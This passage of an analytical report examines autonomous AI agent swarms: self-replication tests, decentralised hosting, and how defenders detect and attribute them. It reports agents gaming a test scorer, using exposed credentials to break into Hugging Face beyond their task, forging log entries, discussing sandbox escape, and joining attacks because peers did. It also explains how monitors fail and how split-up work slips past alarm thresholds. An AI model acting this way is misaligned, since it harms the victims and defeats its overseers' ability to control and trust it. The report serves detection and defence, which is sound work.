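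Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one set of instructions. Without human help, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, breaking in through a different weakness each time. The researchers then stopped it.

The targets were much easier than real ones. Each had a single simple flaw and no defensive software, and each stored login details where an intruder could find them. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack, and every target had the chips the model needed. The result shows that a model can carry out the copying steps, but gives little evidence of how often it would get past competent defenders.

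### Whether a population of copies would grow

A swarm grows only if the average copy starts more than one successor before someone stops it. If an attempt succeeds with probability s, and a copy makes n attempts in its lifetime, the average number of successors is:

R = s × n

Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infections, which spread when each case causes more than one other. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of one in three, a copy would need more than three attempts to pass that threshold. The larger Qwen model succeeded 6 per cent of the time at the third step of a chain, and at that rate a copy would need 17 attempts.

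Air and colleagues say that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. At an hour per attempt, ten days allow 240 attempts, far more than either model would need, so on these figures a low success rate would not prevent growth. But the formula assumes that a copy always has another suitable target within reach, which the researchers did not test. They think finding vulnerable servers with the right chips is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

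The ten-day figure may also be too favourable to the swarm. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that anyone could easily detect the covert spread of a current large model, because such models need so much storage and computing power. Sending a 1.05 TB file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes, even using the line's full capacity. Air and colleagues reply in effect that large transfers and heavy chip use are routine at organisations that work with AI. Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different places. A hospital would have good reason to investigate a terabyte of unexplained traffic, but it is unlikely to own the chips needed to run a copy. The machines best suited to hosting one belong mostly to organisations where the traffic would look normal.

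Exact copying also prevents a swarm from evolving, as Hintze points out, because evolution needs inherited differences. He tested another method, in which a very small model writes out a program that trains its successor, and its mistakes pass to later generations. Some of these lineages improved under selection. But every generation needs a new training run, and Hintze judges that reproducing this way is not yet practical for large models. The copies in a near-term swarm would therefore keep the shared flaws that make identical systems vulnerable, unless someone deliberately retrained them.

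The evidence on coordination is thinner. *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, from Gulf News, mentions OpenAI agents that used a public wiki as a shared message board, but one company controlled those agents. In Air and colleagues' chain, each copy passed the original instructions to the next, and no two had to work together. Neither case shows whether copies on hijacked machines could divide up a complicated attack while defenders were cutting their connections.

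### Three routes and their off switches

A system could run without a centre by copying its weights to other machines, by running an open model on many people's computers, or by moving only its instructions and memory from one paid model to another. Defenders would need a different way to shut it down in each case.

Once an AI system's weights have been copied to other machines, the power to shut down each copy lies with whoever owns or hosts the machine, not with the developer. Stopping all the copies requires someone to find every machine. The copies may still depend on a common source. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of transferring them from the previous machine. Blocking that download would have prevented new copies in those runs, but it would not have stopped the copies already running.

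An open model can also run on a peer-to-peer network, with each participant's computer holding a part of it. Developers have made more progress with training models this way than with running finished ones. In ordinary training, several copies of a model learn from different portions of the data and continually combine what they have learned, which requires very fast connections. Kryś and colleagues describe newer methods that cut this communication by a factor of up to 500. Groups have used these methods to train models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. The copies of one such model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. As of July 2025, these models performed worse than conventionally trained models of similar size.

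In a fully peer-to-peer design, newcomers could join without anyone's permission, and other participants would check their work by cryptographic proof. If one machine failed, the rest would reorganise and replace it. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network might be able to train or run a model with no obvious point at which to intervene. Some developers of these networks have recognised this "no off-switch" problem but had no clear solution. A defender would have to persuade or compel many participants to leave, or find a flaw in the software they all use.

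The number of volunteers could be large. The science project Folding@home once had about 280,000 graphics chips, although Kryś and colleagues caution that AI places very different demands on hardware. Running a model over a network is slow if each fragment of text has to pass through several distant machines before the model can start on the next fragment. A network like this might therefore be better suited to work that can proceed slowly, such as fraud, than to an attack in which the agents have to react quickly to defenders.

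On the last route, the agent never has its own copy of a model. It sends its instructions and a record of what it has done to a company that sells access, and the company's model works out the next step. If that company closes the account, the agent sends the same text to another. The text is tiny compared with a file of weights, so it can move in seconds without a conspicuous transfer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as requiring an agent to reproduce its weights, its application code and the environment in which it runs. This route would not count under that definition, so an assessor who tests only for self-replication would miss it.

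On this route, the model providers can shut the system down, and their control is stronger than the control available on the other two routes because each provider can see the requests and refuse them. But one provider's refusal does not bind the others. Each provider may also see only part of the activity, and an agent that changes provider mid-task will behave somewhat differently, which makes it harder to recognise. The providers would have to share what they know about suspicious accounts, and even then the agent could fall back on an open model. Air and colleagues' test showed that combining closed and open models is feasible, since the Claude and GPT agents used a closed model to break in and left an open one behind.

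### Agents built by states

A state can supply the weights, compute and money for an agent it builds, so only the remaining conditions are in doubt. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations without human direction. They use a standard model that divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's goal. For every stage except the last, they find AI tools that could already do the work alone or nearly so. In 2025, AI still lacked a reliable way to direct those tools towards a goal and decide what to do once inside the target's systems. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a complete agent.

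They expect states to build such agents for two reasons. First, threatening to cut off electricity, fuel or water gives a state leverage over its rivals. Second, an agent could serve as a "dead hand", a weapon that retaliates without human input if an enemy destroys the government or cuts the country off from the internet. This would appeal most to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. In that case the designers would leave out the centre on purpose, and there might be nobody able to call off the weapon even if its victims knew who built it.

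Dubber and Lazar contrast these agents with armed robots, which stop when they run out of fuel or ammunition. The contrast is convincing for ordinary malicious software, which runs on almost any computer. It is weaker for an agent that depends on a large model, because the agent needs scarce chips wherever it runs. The state's own data centres could provide these chips, but a dead hand has to work after an enemy has destroyed or disconnected those centres. The state would have to place copies on foreign servers in advance, where someone might find them, or use a model small enough for common hardware. A government might also hesitate to release a weapon that it could not keep out of its own power grid.

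### Amodei's forecast and its critics

Amodei made his forecast of an internet takeover in September 2026, so its window of six to twelve months runs from March to September 2027. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he is concerned because AI has advanced extremely fast since about the summer and because of the attack on Hugging Face in July. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him describing the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked them to. He argues that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage.

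Amodei used the September forecast of what a swarm could do to argue for slower development. In a follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster, which he compares to rolling dice, because the risk depends on choices such as whether a developer holds back a model when something looks wrong. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) notes that some critics had dismissed earlier warnings about AI as hype.

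Two experts quoted by Gulf News dispute what the July attack shows. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents did what they were trained to do, in a test environment with extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, blames negligence rather than highly capable AI going rogue. Sabin adds that, for the test, OpenAI had switched off the agents' safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous activity.

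If Misra and Guerrero-Saade are right, the attack is weaker evidence that agents can defeat good security, and better containment could prevent many similar attacks. But their objection does not rule out a future swarm seizing large parts of the internet, because agents that pursue an assigned goal too literally can do as much harm as agents with a goal of their own, and companies can be negligent again.

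John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, challenges the forecast more directly. He told Gulf News that a takeover would seem more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. Air and colleagues had published such evidence in May, though only for smaller models and weak targets. Thickstun also argues that today's best models need massive data centres just to run, and that few places could host them. This may overstate what a single copy needs, since a compressed model of a trillion parameters fits on one eight-chip server. However, developers do not publish the sizes of their leading closed models, and some may need several servers. His argument is more persuasive for a swarm large enough to hold the whole internet, which would need many such machines at once.

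Rob T. Lee, of the cybersecurity training organisation SANS Institute, says in Sabin's article that an AI swarm's need for models and compute gives defenders "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A traditional botnet costs its owner little to run because the hijacked devices do the work. If an AI swarm uses commercial models, the provider can watch it and cut it off, and if it uses open ones, the attacker has to pay for chips.

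A swarm is less constrained if it also hijacks the chips it runs on. In Air and colleagues' test, each new copy ran on the machine it had broken into, so outside the laboratory the victim would have paid for the computing. An ordinary botnet can spread to almost any badly protected device, but the swarm would still be competing for a limited number of suitable servers, whose owners would have reason to notice someone else using their expensive chips. These limits make a takeover of the entire internet by a swarm of leading models unlikely within Amodei's period, unless capable models shrink enough to run well on common hardware. A smaller population of open-weight models, launched by a person and spread over rented and hijacked servers, is much more plausible.

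Large losses would not require a takeover. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents could have a global effect by compromising a few widely used software providers. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. A swarm could do similar damage deliberately, even if it ran entirely on one company's servers.

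## Noticing an attack that has no visible author

A company that owns every server a swarm runs on can shut the swarm down, but only after someone notices it. Kidnappers and extortionists announce themselves because they want something, but an AI system that nobody has claimed may never make contact. Defenders then have to recognise the attack from computer records, and usually no single organisation holds all of them.

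### What each party can see

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | The instructions an agent received, its actions with software tools and often its written reasoning | Events on other companies' machines |
| Cloud provider | Who rents each machine, how they pay and how hard the machine is working | What the customer's programs are for |
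| Network operator | Which machines exchange data, when and how much | The content, because most traffic is encrypted |
| Victim | Failed logins, strange commands and copied files on its own systems | Who or what sent the commands, and how many agents took part |

The developer can see the most, but its logs help only if someone reads them, and agents produce far more text than people can read. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the records of about 1,300 agents after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators come from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their work took six days at OpenAI's offices and about $400,000 of AI model use, or roughly $300 per agent. Routine monitoring is shallower and cheaper, but a developer running tens of thousands of agents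 still has to decide how closely to examine them.

If the agents use an open-weight model on someone else's machines, the model's developer sees none of their activity. Agents can also coordinate outside the developer's systems, as OpenAI agents did when they used a public wiki as a message board. The website's owner may then be better placed than the developer to notice.

### How a divided attack can look harmless

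Many alarms depend on a threshold, such as a certain number of suspicious actions from one account in a day. Attackers can stay below it by dividing the work among many agents, so that each does only a little. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline of the July attack, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. If the roughly 700 agents involved had shared those actions equally, each would have taken about 25, or fewer than six a day, though the real division was surely uneven.

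Dividing the work among agents by type also hides it. One agent might search the web for exposed passwords while another checks which of them work and a third copies a file. Each step has innocent explanations, and a different organisation may see each step. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses into a route that nobody would spot by assessing each weakness separately.

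Pooling reports can reveal an attack that is too small for any one company to notice. Suppose 100 companies each see an average of 100 failed logins a day, with a typical random variation (standard deviation) of 10. If a swarm adds five failed logins at each company one day, no company would notice, because chance alone produces a rise of five or more on about three days in ten. Together, the companies expect 10,000 failed logins a day. Their random variations partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is only 10 × √100 = 100. The swarm's 500 extra failed logins are a rise of five standard deviations, which chance would produce less than once in a million days.

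This assumes that failed logins vary independently from company to company. If they also rise and fall together by about 5 per cent, for example because people forget their passwords over a holiday, the standard deviation of the total is about 510. A day with 500 extra failed logins would then look ordinary.

Companies can get round this problem by comparing details that rarely match by chance, such as a particular stolen password, account name or server address. Such matches eventually linked the attack on Hugging Face to its source.

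### Warnings at OpenAI from May to July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the open internet and isolated from one another, but they all had access to an internal store of software packages, where agents had already begun leaving each other notes during training.

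According to OpenAI, the first message dates from 12 May, when an agent asked others to upload a file it could not find. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the open internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access.

On 26 June agents took administrator control of the store. The next day a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. The staff who responded traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store and it failed. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the store and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

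Someone at OpenAI had therefore noticed the messages, the internet access and the takeover before the attack on Hugging Face began. The company treated them largely as separate problems, and it says its incident-response leaders did not see at the time how much the messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing and failing to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some signals could have led to an earlier response.

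OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so the responders had no precedent to recognise. However, there had been a sign that agents would use outsiders' accounts without permission to complete a task. On 26 May, agents used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face's website. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July breach.

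### The attack of 8 to 13 July

The new tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Many had work that was probably impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the agents' message board were among those 198.

Agents began leaving messages in the rebuilt store on the afternoon of 8 July. Late that evening, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started what became the main message board, where it asked for help with an impossible task. Wijk and colleagues counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

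The agents were trying to get the automatic scorer to accept tasks they could not solve. They wrongly believed it would read their records to check how they had obtained their answers, so hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Some thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier tests that would reveal how the scorer worked.

On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July a Hugging Face machine returned confidential data to an agent, and by about 16:00 UTC agents were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one part of the system to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined the attack.

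The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of source code. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently related to the tests, according to the company's timeline, which Schneier quotes. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, a week before OpenAI discovered that its agents were involved.

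Police sometimes expose human networks through informers, but none of these agents alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay away. Many others noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined anyway, sometimes on the grounds that their peers were doing it.

The agents also made little effort to hide from people. They tried to deceive the scorer and get past automatic security checks, but they left tens of thousands of mostly readable messages on their developer's server. A swarm trying to avoid human attention would have been much harder to notice.

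### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face uses an AI model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but adds that the company did not know which model powered it.

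The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Within six hours staff had begun to stop the ExploitGym runs, but they still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in an outside storage account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this request.

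OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. It first disclosed the message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The delays varied widely between one part of the incident and another. The table counts days from the start of each event.

| Event | Began | Noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
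| Agents leave each other messages | 12 May | About 26 May, by an OpenAI team (14 days) | 5 August (85 days) |
| Agents take control of the package store | 26 June | 5 July, by OpenAI (9 days) | By 26 August (at most 61 days) |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face (2 days) | 16 July (5 days) |
| OpenAI's agents are the source of that breach | 11 July | 20 July, by both companies (9 days) | 21 July (10 days) |
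| Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | 19 July, by OpenAI (same day) | By 5 August (at most 17 days) |

The victim noticed the breach a week before the developer did, even though the developer had the agents' complete logs. Hugging Face's own delay may have been partly due to the weekend of 11 and 12 July. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

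The two companies might have found the connection on 17 July, when OpenAI first made contact, if Hugging Face had already found the credentials and server names and they had compared them. They found it three days later, partly by luck, because OpenAI happened to ask about credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. A standing arrangement to exchange such details would not depend on that luck.

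Because of the delay, code and keys from the earlier activity were also still there for other agents to find. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found them and used them to regain administrator control of the package store. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the family of research models involved, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July. The company needed more than a week to find every copy, even though it controlled all the machines.

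### Where the accounts differ

The published accounts give different dates for when the agents began to communicate, mainly because they cover different periods. OpenAI traces the messages back to May. Wijk and colleagues focused on 7 to 13 July, so the board they describe starts on 8 July. The rebuild of the package store had wiped the earlier messages.

Hugging Face's timeline of the breach begins on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on another company's cloud service. The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's own machines on 11 July.

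Hugging Face also refers to "the agent" in its timeline, whereas Wijk and colleagues count about 700 agents. Hugging Face reconstructed much of the activity from the logs of a single outside machine through which the agents worked. It could see many actions but had no direct way to tell how many agents had taken them. A victim may therefore greatly underestimate the size of a swarm.

The accounts of the motive are harder to reconcile. Hugging Face believed that the entire intrusion was an attempt to steal the test answers, and OpenAI also describes a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It identified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them, and obtaining answers or other agents' records for about 30.

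The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. Their conclusion about motive still deserves more weight than Hugging Face's, because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could only infer a motive from what the agents took.

### Leaderless coordination on one company's hardware

Nobody appointed a leader for the swarm. PHASEONE10841 started the main board, then passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this successor issued about 10 per cent of all work assignments while it was active. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, and agents often took up tasks without being told to. The agents also developed rules for objecting to a plan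 or reserving a shared resource, but sometimes ignored those rules.

The coordination was therefore leaderless in the sense that no single agent was essential, though some had much more influence than others. When the main coordinators stopped on 12 July, activity fell sharply but did not end, and a later group of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July. The fall is weak evidence that the coordinators mattered, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time and the attack had revealed little about the scorer.

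The incident is good evidence that agents can organise themselves without a commander. It is much weaker evidence about a swarm that runs on machines belonging to many owners, because these agents ran on OpenAI's own hardware and did not have to find compute or survive an attempt to remove them.

The attack was also unattributed until 20 July. Before then, Hugging Face could close the weaknesses and replace its credentials, but it could not ask the operator to stop the agents.

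### False alarms

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its methods after studying this incident, so it was partly testing the system on a case whose answer it already knew. The claim also doesn't cover how often the system would raise an alarm over harmless activity. When attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines whether staff can act on an alarm.

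Suppose a company monitors 1 million agent sessions a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 99 per cent of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones:

true alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are true = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1 per cent

Staff would face about 1,000 false alarms and 10 true ones a day. OpenAI's new procedure gives staff 30 minutes to check an alarm before they should pause the activity. If every check took that long, they would need about 500 hours of work a day. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

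A better remedy is to wait for two signals of different kinds, such as suspicious reasoning and an unusual network connection. If the second detector is as accurate as the first and errs independently, both will flag about 9.8 of the 10 hostile sessions (10 × 0.99²) but only about 1 of the 999,990 harmless ones (999,990 × 0.001²). The share of alarms that are true rises to 9.8 ÷ 10.8, or about 90 per cent, while the number of attacks caught barely changes.

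The improvement shrinks quickly if the detectors' errors are related. A legitimate security researcher may set off both detectors, because their work involves talk of hacking and unusual network traffic. If one in ten of the first detector's false alarms also sets off the second, about 100 false alarms remain and the share of alarms that are real falls to 9 per cent. Tests like ExploitGym are an extreme case because the agents are assigned to break into software, so hostile-looking activity is normal. This may help explain why the responders on 27 June saw no need to stop the run.

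Two detectors can also fail together if both rely on a record that the agent can alter. Wijk and colleagues found false entries created by the agents in about 7 per cent of the records they examined. These were small experiments and easy to recognise, but the researchers could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that finally reach its scorers and monitors. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different log from the one the investigators received, but neither report establishes this. A detector that takes its data from the network or the victim's machines would avoid the problem.

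Monitoring has a similar weakness when the monitor and the suspect run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on that model. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out deliberate deception.

Suppose a company uses two monitors that each miss 1 per cent of attacks, and it investigates whenever either raises an alarm. If the monitors fail independently, both would miss only 1 attack in 10,000. That would rise to 1 in 100 if they had exactly the same blind spots, because the second monitor would catch nothing that the first missed.

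The evidence that linked OpenAI to the breach on 20 July came from more independent sources. OpenAI had the credentials from its agents' files, while Hugging Face had its own list of stolen credentials and traces of the storage account and server. Matching credentials alone might have misled them, since two unrelated attackers can find the same exposed password. A coincidental match on the credentials, storage account and server together was very unlikely.

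### When ordinary failures look like an attack

OpenAI's staff had seen real signs of an attack and treated them as local problems. The US Homeland Security Secretary's contact made the opposite error, suspecting that a superintelligent AI was behind the November 2026 disruptions at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase. These appear to have been unrelated faults, and IBTimes UK reports ordinary explanations for them.

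Several failures will sometimes occur close together by chance, even though this looks suspicious. Suppose 200 companies and public agencies are prominent enough for an outage to make national news, and each has one such outage a year on average, or 200 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.55 outages a day in total. If the outages are independent, the chance of three or more on a given day is about 1.8 per cent, so this would happen on about seven days a year without any attacker. Clusters of three or more within a week would be far more common.

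A cluster of failures therefore suggests an attack only if there is further evidence of a common cause. Investigators can look for the same stolen credentials, the same unfamiliar program or connections to the same outside account, as in the Hugging Face case. They can also check who made the change that preceded each failure. If a bug or faulty installation was sabotage, the records should show an unauthorised change or an intruder's access. Without such a trace, a hidden AI explains the failures no better than three ordinary faults do, and is much less likely to begin with.

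The Secretary was 98 per cent certain that there had been no cyberattack. If disruption by an AI counts as a cyberattack, that left at most a 2 per cent chance that his contact was right. That chance might justify comparing the three organisations' logs, which would take little effort. It is a poor basis for publicly suggesting that a superintelligent AI had attacked the country, which could cause alarm and draw investigators away from the faults that needed repair.

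## Tracing AI activity to a model, an operator and a responsible party

Attribution means identifying the machine, model, operator and responsible party, each of which requires different evidence. Matching traces can show that several incidents have the same source without revealing whose it is. In July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose agents they were.

| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it | Who usually holds the evidence |
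|---|---|---|
| Which machines did the activity come from? | Network addresses and rental records | The victim, network operators and cloud providers |
| Which AI model chose the actions? | The text and code it produced, and logs of its use | The victim, and the developer of a closed model |
| Who set it running? | Account details, payments and the agent's instructions | Cloud providers, the developer and the operator |
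| Who answers for the harm? | Contracts, safety decisions and what each party knew | The companies involved, from which a court or regulator may demand records |

Answering one question about the source of AI activity can mislead an investigator about another. The fleet that asked about Chengdu Zoo ran on Tencent's machines but used other companies' models. In Air and colleagues' test, Claude agents broke into a server and left a Qwen model running on it. An investigator who examined only that server would have blamed Qwen for the break-in.

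### Attribution as a matter of degree

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than as a problem that is either solved or unsolved. At the tactical level, technicians work out how the intruder got in and what they did. At the operational level, analysts combine those findings with other intelligence to judge what kind of attacker had the skill and motive. At the strategic level, leaders decide who is responsible and whether the evidence is good enough to act on. Rid and Buchanan conclude that "attribution is what states make of it", because the result depends on a government's time, skill and political will as well as on the traces the intruder left.

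Confidence usually falls from one step to the next. Suppose a defender is 95 per cent sure which rented machine an attack came from. If so, the defender is 90 per cent sure who holds the account, and then 80 per cent sure that the account holder launched the agent and not a thief. The chance that all three conclusions are right is:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 68 per cent

A government that quoted only the 95 per cent would make its case against the account holder look much stronger than it is.

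Rid and Buchanan did not need to ask which model was involved, because in 2014 a human intruder decided what to do. With AI agents, identifying the model can be the quickest way to advance an investigation, because the developer of a closed model can search its logs for the activity.

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that large attacks are easier to attribute than small ones. The victim of a large attack has more reason to pay for a thorough investigation. A serious attack on a well-protected target also takes long preparation, which gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake. If each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving a trace that identifies the attacker, someone who took 10 actions would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving at least one, while someone who took 17,000 would have about an 82 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999^17,000).

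AI agents weaken part of this argument. Large operations used to involve many people, any of whom might talk, defect or log in from home. A swarm can take thousands of actions for one person, so the extra traces may lead investigators to the machines and the model but not to a human. The calculation also holds only if mistakes are independent, but agents that all follow one careful procedure may make none. Even so, scale greatly helped investigators in the best-documented case so far.

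### Agents on a German programming wiki

In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). They published their findings on 4 September and attributed the agents to OpenAI.

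SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents made their first successful edit on 24 May and then used the site as a message board, leaving one another answers to the web research questions they were working on in timed rounds. A moderator noticed and began deleting their pages in June, but the agents wrote new ones faster than he could remove them. Von Arx and her colleagues later rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

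The researchers had no access to OpenAI's systems, so they relied on five kinds of clue.

**User names.** The agents used more than 3,700 names, and about half, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link to OpenAI. The names were a good reason to look at OpenAI first, but they proved little by themselves because anyone can type such a name. The agents themselves created an account whose name was almost identical to an administrator's, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* (2026). A model can also be wrong about who made it, since its training data may include text written by other companies' models.

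**Network addresses.** About 98.5 per cent of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. An address is hard to fake when two machines exchange data, because the replies would go to the faked address instead of the sender. The addresses are therefore strong evidence that the agents' traffic reached the internet through Azure. They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI was the operator, because many other companies use Azure and an impostor could rent a machine there or break into one.

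The content of the task narrows the possible sources to organisations that train or test AI models, since AI companies often use timed research questions for this. A rival developer, a university or a contractor could have been running a similar test. A match with OpenAI's unpublished questions would point to OpenAI much more strongly, but only OpenAI could confirm it.

No person could have written so many messages so quickly, but a simple program could have. The agents' reactions are better evidence that an AI model was involved. On 19 June, when the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent responded by pointing the others to a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". A simple program would not do that by itself, though a person directing it might.

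On 21 June, the wiki began receiving visits from addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco, in a pattern that looked like a person browsing. The agents stopped editing the next day. An outsider would find it hard to fake those visits. OpenAI staff might have visited only because they had heard that someone was using the company's name, but in that case they could not have stopped the agents. An impostor watching the wiki's public logs could have seen the visits and stopped the agents then, though that would have taken unusual patience.

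The strength of the last clue depends on the dates. The period from 24 May to 22 June is about four weeks, but *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) says the activity lasted six weeks, and *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) says roughly two months. The longer periods may include failed attempts or activity on other sites. Nolan also reports that the activity stopped abruptly after the visits.

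The first three clues are good at ruling out an unrelated operator and bad at ruling out an impostor. Suppose investigators begin by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the agents are OpenAI's, a 79 per cent chance that they belong to someone unrelated, and a 1 per cent chance that someone is imitating OpenAI. Suppose also that the names, addresses and tasks together would appear with probability 0.4 if the agents were OpenAI's, 0.001 if they were unrelated and 0.8 if they were an imitation. Multiplying each pair gives:

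OpenAI: 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08

unrelated operator: 0.79 × 0.001 = 0.00079

impostor: 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008

These are about 90, 1 and 9 per cent of the total. The chance of an impostor has risen ninefold because an impostor would choose these clues. If the visits and the sudden stop are ten times as likely when the agents are OpenAI's as when they are not, OpenAI's share rises to about 99 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why one clue that an impostor could not easily arrange may be stronger evidence than thousands of user names.

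### What OpenAI acknowledged and what remains in dispute

Before publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Seetharaman and Satter that the company could not respond to a report it had not seen. The next day, OpenAI said in a statement that "our agents wrote to several internet sites" in what it called the "wiki incident". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026) prints the statement in full. This admission is better evidence about the operator than any of the outside clues, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to falsely claim the agents as its own. The statement does not name the model, describe the task or give the date OpenAI found out.

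That date affects how we judge the company's behaviour. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks" before September, but the visits from the company's network began 75 days before the report came out. Both could be true if the employees who stopped the agents did not tell senior managers.

The parties also disagree about whether the agents tried to hack the wiki. According to Ars Technica, the agents' posts discussed ways to impersonate moderators and to plant code on the wiki that would run in visitors' browsers. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, considered the efforts to tamper with the site a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed this. A later article, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman, 2026), describes the wider message-posting as short of hacking and in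 some ways closer to spam.

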